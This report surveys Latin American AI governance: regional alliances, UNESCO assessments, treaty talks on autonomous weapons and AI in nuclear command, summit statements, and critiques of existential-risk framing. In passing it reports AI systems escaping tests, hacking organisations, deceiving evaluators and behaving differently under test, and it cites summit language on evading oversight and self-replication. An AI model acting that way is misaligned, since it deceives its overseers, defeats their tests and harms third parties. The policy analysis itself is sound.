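In November 2026, ministers of the Ibero-American community, which joins Latin American countries with Spain, Portugal and Andorra, launched an AI alliance in Madrid. It aims to strengthen members' digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty, according to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) and El Día's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). The ministers' Madrid Declaration sets 13 priorities for "safe, ethical and responsible" AI. The ones El Día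 describes concern trustworthy AI, secure data exchange, technological sovereignty and the protection of languages and cultures.

The Ibero-American AI alliance has little money. ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026) reports that 20 countries joined and that voluntary contributions will be at most €500,000 a year. Even if each country gave that much, the total would be €10 million a year. The European Commission estimates that it costs tens of millions of euros to train a model of the size at which the EU presumes capabilities high enough to pose systemic risk, so the alliance could not pay for one such training run. It could pay for a small team to test models developed by others.

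Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the agreement, so it had broad consensus but not unanimity, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Two days later, at the heads of state summit, Argentina's President Milei also distanced himself from the agreements on AI, according to Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026). His refusal fits his preference for light regulation. It could weaken any joint work on advanced models, because the region's largest community of AI safety researchers is in Argentina.

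CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, works on these subjects through a separate process. It coordinates eLAC, a digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean, which the Montevideo ministers wanted their own plans to match. The texts' names are easy to confuse. A *Declaración de Santiago* (2024) came from a ministerial conference on the information society in November 2024, and Despertar Matinal's *Más de 20 naciones aprueban la Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo* (2026) describes a declaration of October 2026, four months after the declaration on AI ethics.

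### Measuring countries instead of models

UNESCO offers governments the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which the Montevideo Declaration describes as a way to diagnose how far each country has put the Recommendation into practice. The Declaration calls for an assessment in every country of the region. Each assessment produces a national report with recommendations, which the government can publish and act on.

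Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), the position paper from civil society groups and universities, lists Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay among the governments that had finished an assessment. Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay and Peru have also published reports since April 2025.

Chile's science ministry revised the national AI policy after completing an assessment, which shows that an assessment can change policy. An assessment can also identify problems that would hamper a government in an AI emergency, such as a shortage of trained officials.

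UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) assesses countries, so national reports on Chile, Brazil and Mexico would not show whether a model deceives its evaluators. That depends on the model, and the answer would be the same in all three countries, so one well-equipped laboratory could test for it on behalf of them all.

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) compiles the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) with CEPAL. According to Globethics, the 2025 edition assesses 19 countries on more than 100 subindicators and sorts them into pioneers, adopters and explorers. It found that the region attracts 1.12% of the world's AI investment, that a few countries do most of the research, and that few Latin Americans sit on the bodies that set technical standards.

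The index's finding on skills is probably the most relevant to safety. Basic AI literacy is spreading faster in the region than specialised and frontier skills, and a public body that wanted to test advanced models would have to hire from the small pool of people with those advanced skills. The results that Globethics cites do not include a measure of safety capacity. A country could therefore improve on all of them, with more investment, research and graduates, without anyone there testing a frontier model for dangerous behaviour.

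Scores for good governance can also mislead. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which rates countries on AI and democratic values, gave Argentina 9 points in 2026. Only Uruguay scored higher among the Latin American countries whose scores Globethics quotes. Months later, Argentina's government was one of two that rejected the Madrid agreement.

### Do ethics instruments prepare states for advanced AI?

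UNESCO designed its Recommendation to address harms beyond those of 2021. The European platform AI4Europe, in *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as an evolving framework for dealing with the "known and unknown impacts" of AI. On this view, a government can cope better with future dangers, without having to predict them, if it has officials who understand AI, routinely assesses the effects of systems before and after release, and requires that people always answer for their systems.

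The regional process has created a contact person in each participating government and a working group that meets regularly, which no national law could do. If Chile's health ministry learned that a model used across the region behaves well only when it detects a test, it could warn its counterparts in Peru and Uruguay through people who already know one another. The ministers can also revise the roadmap at each summit, so they could add frontier models without negotiating a new treaty.

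The counterargument is that a framework covering unknown impacts in general does not make anyone study a particular one. After the Santiago ministers called for analysis of unimagined scenarios, the next summit commissioned 11 products about already well-known problems. The Santiago and Montevideo declarations and the first roadmap show none of the five markers, partly because they are not laws, and nobody would expect a declaration to set a deadline for incident reports. But ministers can use a roadmap to commission studies, and they could have asked for one on advanced models, as they did on racism and water use.

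Responsibility is also different from control. A rule that a person must answer for an AI system gives its developer a good reason to be careful, which may prevent some accidents, but it does not give a government the means to detect or stop a system that has begun to evade correction.

Timing partly excuses the Santo Domingo ministers, who met a month before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had escaped tests. If the next summit takes place in 2027 as scheduled, it will show whether the roadmap can adapt to such events.

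The position paper that Globethics coordinated goes further than the ministers' texts of 2023 and 2024. Thirty organisations from the region contributed to it before a UN meeting in July 2026, and 18, including CENIA, endorsed the final version. They put present and proven risks first, but "without neglecting" those of frontier models and of agents that act with little human intervention. They also want accountability rules for such systems and for AI that has military or criminal uses as well as civilian ones.

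Their most practical proposal is a regional capacity to test and certify AI systems, so that governments need not rely on developers' assessments of their own products. Laboratories in different countries would recognise one another's results and cooperate with the international network of AI safety institutes. This would suit a region where few countries could afford a full institute alone. If governments paid for it and developers gave it access, it would also provide a public body able to evaluate frontier models, a marker that most of the region's bills fail.

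The rest of the paper still deals mostly with present harms. It calls on governments to ban seven kinds of AI, including lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring and mass biometric surveillance, but not systems designed to resist being switched off. It cites an international safety report, apparently the one Bengio leads, for a figure on sexual deepfakes. It discusses frontier developers mainly to say that they should report how well their models handle Indigenous languages and help pay to preserve those languages.

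The proposed laboratories reflect the same priorities. They would test systems on regional data broken down by language and gender, which is a good way to find bias. Checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test requires other methods and some frontier AI skills that are scarce in the region.

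## Do Latin American governments raise control of AI in international talks?

Latin American governments do raise control of AI in talks about weapons. In February 2023 nearly every government in Latin America and the Caribbean called for a treaty to keep people in control of autonomous weapons, and in 2025 Mexico led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Governments in the region have said much less about controlling the most capable civilian models. Brazil, Chile and Mexico have each signed a summit statement that mentions problems of controlling AI, but when governments from the region shape the texts themselves, they mainly ask for access to AI, help with development, and limits on the power of a few countries and companies.

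### The Belén Communiqué

Autonomous weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets, without a person choosing each one. Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, held the region's first intergovernmental meeting about them in San José on 23 and 24 February 2023. More than 30 states adopted its main outcome, the Belén Communiqué, while the United States and Russia sent observers. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* describes the meeting in detail. Its two authors work for Human Rights Watch and campaign for a treaty, and one of them addressed the conference, so their praise for it should be read with some caution, but they quote the communiqué closely.

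The signatories called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" over weapons. They wanted to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and to keep individuals and states answerable for what their weapons do. They also promised to promote the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations.

The communiqué leaves open which weapons the treaty should ban. Just Security reports that the Stop Killer Robots campaign, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many states want to ban weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under strict rules, which the ICRC's director for the Americas set out for Caribbean governments in *Regulating autonomous weapons*. For example, the rules might let armed forces use these weapons only against clearly military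 objects, such as missiles, tanks and aircraft, and only where there are no civilians. Commanders would have to limit the area, duration and scale of an attack, and people would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time and deactivate it.

A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles for ten minutes on the open sea could meet these conditions, but a drone that spends a day over a city looking for armed men could not, because it targets people among civilians. Having an operator approve each target would not help much if a new one appeared every few seconds. Many real weapons fall between these two cases, and governments have not agreed on where to draw the line. In May 2025 it was still unclear what exactly counts as an autonomous weapon and how a law could express meaningful human control, according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025).

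Caribbean governments were more specific than the Belén signatories. In a declaration of 6 September 2023, members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) committed to seeking a ban on "unpredictable or uncontrollable" weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, and on those designed or used to attack people (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, 2023). The wording covers both weapons that are uncontrollable because their commanders gave them too much freedom and weapons whose software evades attempts to stop them. The second case is loss of control in the strict sense, and the declaration is one of the few official texts from the region that would apply to it, though only in weapons.

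When diplomats talk about losing control of weapons, they usually mean people handing decisions over to machines, rather than losing control of AI itself. *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* (Spoljaric Egger, 2023) warned delegates in San José that autonomous weapons without limits could lead to a "loss of control over the use of force". Like UNESCO's rule on life-and-death decisions, this warning mainly concerns handing over decisions in this way.

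### Three years without a treaty

Most talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The Belén signatories agreed to work in other forums as well. In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, described this as one of the communiqué's main achievements, partly because it brought in Caribbean states that do not belong to the CCW. The group also noted that the states had set a clear goal but no specific plan for reaching it.

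The treaty's supporters have done well in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 5 November 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, to hold talks in New York that were open to all states for the first time. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) called this a small step. When the talks took place in May 2025, the campaign's director told UN News that governments increasingly agreed on banning some systems and regulating others but were "not yet negotiating".

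The CCW's members could have started negotiating rules on autonomous weapons at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two countries weakened it over the last days. "Protocol" became "instrument", the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed, and "negotiate" became "elaborate". Russia's delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised it to accept any negotiations. The members will now try to agree by consensus on an instrument whose legal status is undecided. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous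 weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

Latin American governments could still pursue a treaty elsewhere. Just Security points to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the UN, and the nuclear ban treaty, which they negotiated through the General Assembly. It argues that willing states can finish such a treaty within 15 months. But the United States and Russia would probably stay out, and the region needs a treaty mainly to restrain countries that develop these weapons. Supporters hope a treaty would make the weapons less acceptable even to countries that do not sign.

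The region is no longer united on military AI either. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution to hold informal talks in Geneva on the implications of military AI for peace and security. The vote was 167 to 5, with five abstentions that included Argentina and Nicaragua, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against the resolution. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation feared a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Argentina's President Milei later refused to join the Ibero-American agreements on AI, which suggests that his government has similar doubts about international rules.

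### Mexico and AI in nuclear command

Mexico also led a resolution on AI in the systems that governments use to detect a nuclear attack, pass on information and send orders to their nuclear forces. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to OKDIARIO's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026).

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear weapons systems that use AI until all nuclear weapons are gone. It urged the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry them out. It also put the subject on the agenda of its next session. The resolution does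 not bind states and creates no inspections.

The Assembly worried mainly that AI would mislead people or rush them. It listed malfunctions, hacking, biased data and hallucinations, in which a system produces false information. Any of these could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch, which the Assembly called catastrophic. Suppose an early-warning system mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, leaving a president six minutes to respond. The president still makes the decision, but on false information and with little time to check it. This is a catastrophic risk from AI, but it is not loss of control in the strict sense because the system has not escaped human control.

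Four nuclear powers have accepted part of what the resolution demands. China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and France and Britain have a similar policy, as the Assembly noted in the resolution. Yet *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it. One likely reason is that the resolution covers the whole command system, including software that filters the information a leader sees, while the joint Chinese and American promise covers only the decision to launch. The resolution also invites other states to ask how that system works.

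Mexico has continued to raise the issue. At a forum in New York on 29 November 2026, Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission, warned that AI's speed could leave people less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. He accepted that AI might help governments identify threats more accurately, but said they now have to track how complex systems behave as well as what their rivals intend (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

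Five days later, the 75 countries committed to the nuclear ban treaty called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the president of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons still saw signs of influence, because Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France had extended compensation for victims of its own tests. But both steps concern past tests and are much easier for a nuclear power to accept than outside scrutiny of its command systems.

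This diplomacy continues an old tradition. In 1967 Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in an inhabited region. By 1979 all five recognised nuclear powers had ratified a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members, though they attached their own interpretations. In 2017 the Costa Rican diplomat Elayne Whyte Gómez chaired the negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty.

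Tlatelolco is an encouraging precedent for Latin American influence over frontier AI, because countries without a dangerous technology won promises from those that had it. But the nuclear powers gave up little by making those promises, since none of them planned to attack Latin America. Resolution 80/23, by contrast, calls on them to change how they run their own arsenals, and a demand for limits on frontier models would likewise affect a technology that the United States and China consider vital.

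### What the region signed at the AI summits

Britain hosted the first international summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Brazil and Chile were the only Latin American countries to endorse its declaration, which warns of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models and of "unintended issues of control". The latter phrase also appears in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which was adopted later.

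The ministerial statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Chile and Mexico signed but Brazil did not, is more explicit. Ministers recognised severe risks from models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. This is probably the clearest description of loss of control that any Latin American government has endorsed, and it closely matches the deceptive model in the earlier examples.

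At the Paris summit in February 2025, Brazil, Chile and Mexico were among the countries that signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The statement covers access, jobs, energy use and market concentration, but does not mention AI that evades human control. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The organisers of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 also emphasised development and wider access to AI resources. The summits therefore moved towards Latin American priorities, though mainly because the hosts and the politics had changed.

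Signing a statement at another government's summit is weak evidence of concern, because it requires almost nothing of the signatory and a minister may sign to gain a seat at the next meeting. The signatures do show that Brazilian, Chilean and Mexican officials knew about the problem, so ignorance is unlikely to explain its absence from national bills.

All three governments also nominated experts to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025. The panel commented on the report, while a separate team of researchers under Bengio wrote it and made the final decisions about its content. The nominations linked the governments to research on loss of control, but do not show that the governments agreed with its conclusions.

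In mid-2026 no Latin American government was a member or observer of the international network of AI safety institutes, where government testers compare their methods. None ran a working institute, though Brazil had said in Paris that it would create one. Kenya was a member despite having no frontier AI developer, so a country does not need one to join.

Governments could cooperate on some safety work before they have institutes. Ebner and colleagues found that near-term cooperation is most feasible on training, incident reporting and shared definitions of risks, none of which requires access to a company's computing power or secrets. They found that Latin America lacks a regional framework like the African Union's, and they expect no binding regional agreement soon. They recommend starting with non-binding statements and informal meetings that include researchers and civil society.

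### BRICS and the UN

Brazil had more influence over the text when it hosted the July 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Russia. In Rio de Janeiro the leaders issued a statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role and stressed digital sovereignty, fair competition and developing countries' access to technology. Brazil is the only full member from Latin America, so the statement does not represent the region, but its priorities resemble those of the ministers in Montevideo and Santo Domingo.

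A month later the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session was due in Geneva in July 2026. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations for both. Access was again a central concern, since the poorest countries had been absent from most earlier AI talks. The panel could still study loss of control, because its task is to assess AI's risks as well as its opportunities. However, the Assembly limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, so diplomats who want to discuss autonomous weapons must do so elsewhere.

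Nicaragua co-sponsored a Russian draft resolution on AI at the UN, along with Belarus, Burkina Faso and North Korea. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved it in November 2026 amid disagreement over who should govern AI. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) quotes a Russian diplomat as saying that the draft's supporters want a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. The draft excludes military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

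The United States and the European Union objected to the Russian draft, which passed by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Коммерсантъ reports 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Nicaragua had abstained on military AI a year earlier, so its support for the draft looks more like a position on who should hold power over AI than a concern about human control.

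### From weapons to civilian AI

There are good reasons to expect governments that insist on human control of weapons to demand it for civilian AI too. Both demands rest on the idea that people should be able to understand, supervise and stop a powerful system. Some of the same people also work on both issues. Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, helped to present the Belén Communiqué in 2023 and two years later co-led the talks on the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Mexico's warning that governments must keep track of how complex systems behave applies equally to an AI agent that runs a power grid. Companies can also sell the same general-purpose model to a bank and an army.

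Some parts of meaningful human control would be hard to transfer from weapons to AI agents. A commander can decide on each attack because attacks are separate events with obvious consequences. An AI agent that manages a company's software might take thousands of small actions a day, and the company uses it to avoid approving each one. The ICRC's demands for timely intervention and deactivation would transfer better, and Argentina's Brügge bill and Chile's 2023 motion already contain similar demands.

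So far, there is little evidence that these international commitments have shaped domestic policy. Brazil endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, but the AI bill its Senate passed in December 2024 does not name loss of control or require tests for it. Chile had also endorsed the declaration before President Boric sent his AI bill to Congress in May 2024. The Seoul statement came two weeks too late to influence that bill, but the lighter substitute of December 2026 is even further from the statement's concerns. Mexico signed in Seoul and led the work on nuclear command, but its main AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 do not appear to deal with systems that evade oversight. Costa Rica's national strategy emphasises ethics.

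The regional declarations on AI ethics follow the same pattern, although ministers approved the first of them only eight months after the Belén conference.

How governments divide the work probably contributes to this. Disarmament diplomats handle weapons in Geneva and in the First Committee, while science ministries and legislators usually handle civilian AI. The UN reinforces the division by excluding military AI from its new panel and Dialogue. As a result, diplomats who have spent years defining meaningful human control may never meet the officials who draft legal provisions on chatbots.

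In Colombia, two Bogotá universities have organised a series of round tables on AI regulation with participants from different sectors, and devoted the thirteenth to lethal autonomous weapons. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Décimotercera Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia*, the organisers wanted to discuss what these weapons mean for Colombia in light of both the international talks and two AI bills in Congress, one of them from the Petro government.

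## Why do many Latin American scholars distrust talk of existential risk?

Many Latin American critics think that the main danger of AI comes from the companies and governments that control it, and that warnings about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) distract from this. Some argue from colonial history, others from racist policing or the region's dependence on American technology, and a few doubt on technical grounds that machines could escape control at all. Only the technical doubt, if correct, would make loss of control unlikely. The other arguments concern who has power over AI and whose suffering counts, and someone could accept them all and still think the most advanced AI models are dangerous.

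### Data colonialism

Ulises Mejias, a Mexican-born media scholar working in the United States, developed the thesis of data colonialism with the British sociologist Nick Couldry in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). In their account, colonisers took resources, built unequal relations that let them keep taking, kept most of the benefits, and spread ideas that made the arrangement seem natural. They argue that technology companies now do the same with data about people's lives. A delivery app in Mexico City, for example, records every courier's route and every customer's habits. The company profits from those records, while the couriers have no say in how it uses them.

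Paola Ricaurte, a researcher at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, extends the argument to knowledge. She builds on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who held that colonial hierarchies outlived colonial rule. In a 2019 article she criticised three assumptions behind enthusiasm for data: that data reflect reality, that analysing them produces the most valuable knowledge, and that the results lead to better decisions. Under these assumptions, a community whose knowledge does not fit into a dataset loses influence over decisions about its own land or schools. Mejias, Couldry and Ricaurte founded Tierra Común, a network of scholars and activists who want to resist data colonialism.

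The thesis gives two reasons to distrust talk of existential risk. First, it is odd to reserve the word "catastrophe" for the future if the taking of data and labour is already a disaster for the people it happens to. Second, if colonial powers always had a story to justify what they took, critics will be suspicious of the story that a few American companies must build superintelligence because someone less careful might do it first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* draws this conclusion for the global South in general. It argues that wealthy parties in the North, by framing the risks as existential, bring more capital into the digital economy and treat colonial injustice as collateral damage. It objects to ranking existential risk first, but does not dismiss it.

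*Technofeudalism and Digital Colonialism*, an article from a Brazilian Jesuit university, applies the same reasoning to AI. It describes a new international division of labour and knowledge in which corporations hold the data, infrastructure and computing power, and the global South remains subordinate.

These arguments explain who profits from AI, but they barely address whether companies can control what they build. A company can take data unjustly and also lose control of the model it trains on that data. The smallpox epidemic that reached Mexico in 1520 is a colonial parallel. The Spanish did not plan it and could not have stopped it, but it helped their conquest, and Indigenous people suffered most.

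### Algorithmic racism and the police

The Brazilian researcher Tarcízio Silva popularised the term "algorithmic racism" in Brazil, notably in his book *Racismo algorítmico* (2022). He argues that in a society already shaped by white privilege, technology strengthens the racial ordering of knowledge, resources, space and violence, a problem that goes beyond biased training data. He also describes a double opacity, in which people treat technology as neutral and deny that racism structures their society, so a police chief can present a facial recognition system as a purely technical purchase.

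The main Brazilian evidence comes from facial recognition. In 2019, the Network of Security Observatories, a group of Brazilian research centres, recorded 151 arrests in five states, and 90.5% of the people whose race was known were Black. In the 2022 census, just over 55% of Brazilians described themselves as black or brown. O Panóptico's figure for arrests in Rio closely matches the network's count and may come from it.

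These figures do not show how much of the disparity comes from the software. If the police load a list of wanted people who are mostly Black, the people arrested will be mostly Black even if the system is perfectly accurate. That would hardly be a defence for Tarcízio Silva, who studies cameras, warrants and police as one system. But the remedy depends on the cause. Better software might prevent some false matches, but only a change in policing, or a ban, would deal with the rest of the disparity.

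In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva, who works in Belo Horizonte, and Serena Oduro, who works in New York, connect this kind of harm directly to AI safety. They draw on the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. They conclude that whoever sets the scope of AI safety decides whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias.

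Their best evidence for this comes from the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. These frameworks set triggers, which are capability levels at which a company must add safeguards or hold back a model. The triggers typically concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and loss of control. Most frameworks have no trigger for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

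A safety researcher could reply that tests for bias will not find deception. That is a good reason for separate teams, but it does not explain why only one team's findings should be able to delay a release. NVIDIA's rule suggests that a company can cover both kinds of harm in one framework.

Silva and Oduro also follow the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres in tracing the AI safety movement's ideas back to eugenics. This may help explain why some members of the movement neglect racism. It is weaker evidence about the risk itself, because the history of an idea does not determine whether a model will resist being switched off.

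### Dependency and digital sovereignty

Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a Brazilian sociologist and longtime advocate of free software, argues that Brazil gives away the raw material of AI when its public bodies and universities keep their data on American companies' servers. The companies learn from the data and sell services back to Brazil, while Brazilians lose the chance to learn how to build such systems. He wants public infrastructure under Brazilian control. He and the political scientist Sylvia Iasulaitis co-edited *Estudos sociopolíticos da Inteligência Artificial* (2025), a collection on the politics of AI.

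In *Epistemological, Political, and Technological Challenges in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Venturini similarly argues for state policies based on technological sovereignty, social justice and diverse forms of knowledge, using Brazil's national AI plan as the main example.

Furtado and Evangelista, researchers at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, apply an older critique by the Brazilian philosopher Álvaro Vieira Pinto to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. Vieira Pinto wrote about how societies turn technology into an ideology. He warned that people who treat technical progress as a force with its own direction stop asking who chose that direction and who gains from it. Furtado and Evangelista call this the fetishisation of technology. The criticism applies equally to promises that artificial general intelligence will cure every disease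 and to warnings that it will kill everyone, since both can make human decisions look inevitable.

The most recent version of the dependency argument concerns time. In *Soberania cronocomputacional e a expropriação do tempo*, Aragon (2026) writes that a flood warning is useless if it arrives after the flood. As states come to rely on AI to interpret events and respond to them, whoever controls the infrastructure can affect how fast a government acts. Aragon points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 61% of the world cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026. On 19 November the United States introduced new licensing requirements for certain advanced chips going to Brazil and four other countries. Aragon accepts that this is not an embargo. However, American-owned companies are exempt if they report certain information, so two firms in the same Brazilian city may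 face different rules.

Aragon also gives two examples of suppliers cutting off customers. In June 2024 the US Treasury restricted the supply of some software and computing services to Russia. In September 2025 Microsoft suspended some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after investigating reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. Aragon argues that, whatever Microsoft's reasons, a private company had the power to switch off part of a state's equipment.

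A government in this position may well find debates about runaway AI remote. People who fear loss of control worry that nobody could turn an AI system off, but this government's immediate problem is that someone else can turn its systems off. This happened in the Microsoft case, when the services stopped after the company's decision.

Digital sovereignty would not solve the problem of losing control of AI. If Brazil built its own frontier model in a public data centre, Brazilians would decide how it was used, but the model might still deceive its evaluators. Dependence on foreign models does make loss of control more dangerous. A hospital in Recife that relies on a foreign model cannot inspect it, and may have no substitute if the developer has to shut it down.

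### Can a pattern detector escape control?

Other critics doubt that AI systems are capable of escaping. In *Não é a IA que vai matar a humanidade*, the Brazilian writer Francine Oliveira (2026) calls AI a great detector and repeater of patterns whose developers determine how it works. She places the danger entirely in human intentions, arguing that AI would kill people only if its developers wanted it to, and she adds that they do.

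The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, probably Brazil's best-known critic of the idea of machine intelligence, says that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argued that the brain does not work like a digital computer and that no digital computer could reproduce the human mind. He sees intelligence as a property of living organisms, and he worries that people will become more like machines as they adapt to them.

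Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a Chilean computer scientist, is more concerned with incompetence. He helped lead the writing of the principles for responsible algorithms that the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists, issued in 2022. The first principle requires the people who build and deploy a system to have the competence and authority to do so. On this view, AI does damage mainly because people use it for jobs it cannot do, such as inferring someone's character from their face.

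It is unclear whether Nicolelis or Baeza-Yates has changed his view since 2025. Better models alone would not refute Nicolelis, because his claim is about what a mind is, and a machine might perform very well without one. For the same reason, his claim does not rule out loss of control. Anthropic's models harmed the three organisations they hacked, whether or not the models were conscious. The incident also counts against Oliveira's premise, because the developer did not intend the harm. It fits Baeza-Yates's concern better, because a developer that cannot contain its own test lacks some of the competence his principles require.

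A Brazilian reply along these lines appeared two months after Oliveira's article. In *As máquinas poderão exterminar os humanos?*, Aires (2026) writes that machines are gaining more and more operational autonomy, even if they cannot have consciousness, feelings or a will of their own. That autonomy is what matters for control, because a program that can move money, write code and rent servers can do damage without wanting anything.

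Some critics on the academic left are also impatient with dismissals of AI. In *Da inteligência coletiva à democracia aumentada* (2026), Felipe Fortes and Giuseppe Cocco, a philosopher and a social historian at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, try to clear up what their subtitle calls the great "denialist" confusion about AI. Their main interest is democracy and collective intelligence, so their dissent does not align them with those who warn of extinction.

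### What Reynaldo Aragon says is hidden

Aragon (2026) brought several of these arguments together in *IA: Onde está a ameaça à humanidade?* ("AI: Where is the threat to humanity?"), which the website Outras Palavras published in September 2026. Aragon was responding to news that had reached Brazil a few days earlier: Jacob Coxon had left the American company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Erlich (2026) reported this in VEJA magazine (*Pesquisador da Anthropic alerta para risco da IA ‘matar todos nós’*).

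According to the essay's summary, fear is growing of superintelligences that turn against their creators, but this "hypothetical" risk hides a real one. Corporations are acquiring enough knowledge to reorganise human relations, and the summary argues that societies must stop them.

Aragon argues that the risk of superintelligence hides the risk of corporate power. This is a causal claim that people who look at superintelligence fail to see the corporations, and it goes further than ranking corporate power as the greater danger. The harm he describes is also larger than a wrongful arrest or a refused loan. He, too, is warning of a catastrophe, in which corporations gain power over society as a whole.

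Aragon begins with Coxon, under a heading about builders who start to be afraid. He notes that Coxon had spent almost three years at the frontier of AI and had left one of the companies that invest most in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He writes that Coxon did not leave because of salary. Oliveira was more suspicious. She called Coxon's statement vague, noted that he had opened his X account only in January, and asked who would benefit from the news. If such warnings are advertising, the public learns little about AI from them. If the fear is sincere, as Aragon's opening suggests, it is evidence that people inside the companies think those companies are behaving recklessly, which supports his case against corporate power.

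Aragon explains how that power works in *A ética depois do algoritmo* (2026), an essay from five days before the resignation. He argues that an algorithm's power begins before any decision, when it selects what people see and which options seem relevant. Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate has the best health policy still chooses freely, but the chatbot has already selected which policies to mention. Companies try to remove every obstacle between a wish and its fulfilment. He says some obstacles are useless, but others give people time to check a fact or reconsider an impulse. He accepts that algorithms have not replaced human freedom and that AI can greatly increase what people can do. He sees the danger when people delegate an ability that then becomes indispensable, opaque and difficult to take back.

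That resembles both gradual disempowerment and a loss of control, although people lose control to companies and their products rather than to a rebellious machine. Aragon and the safety researchers disagree about who would end up in charge, but both fear that people would be unable to reverse the process.

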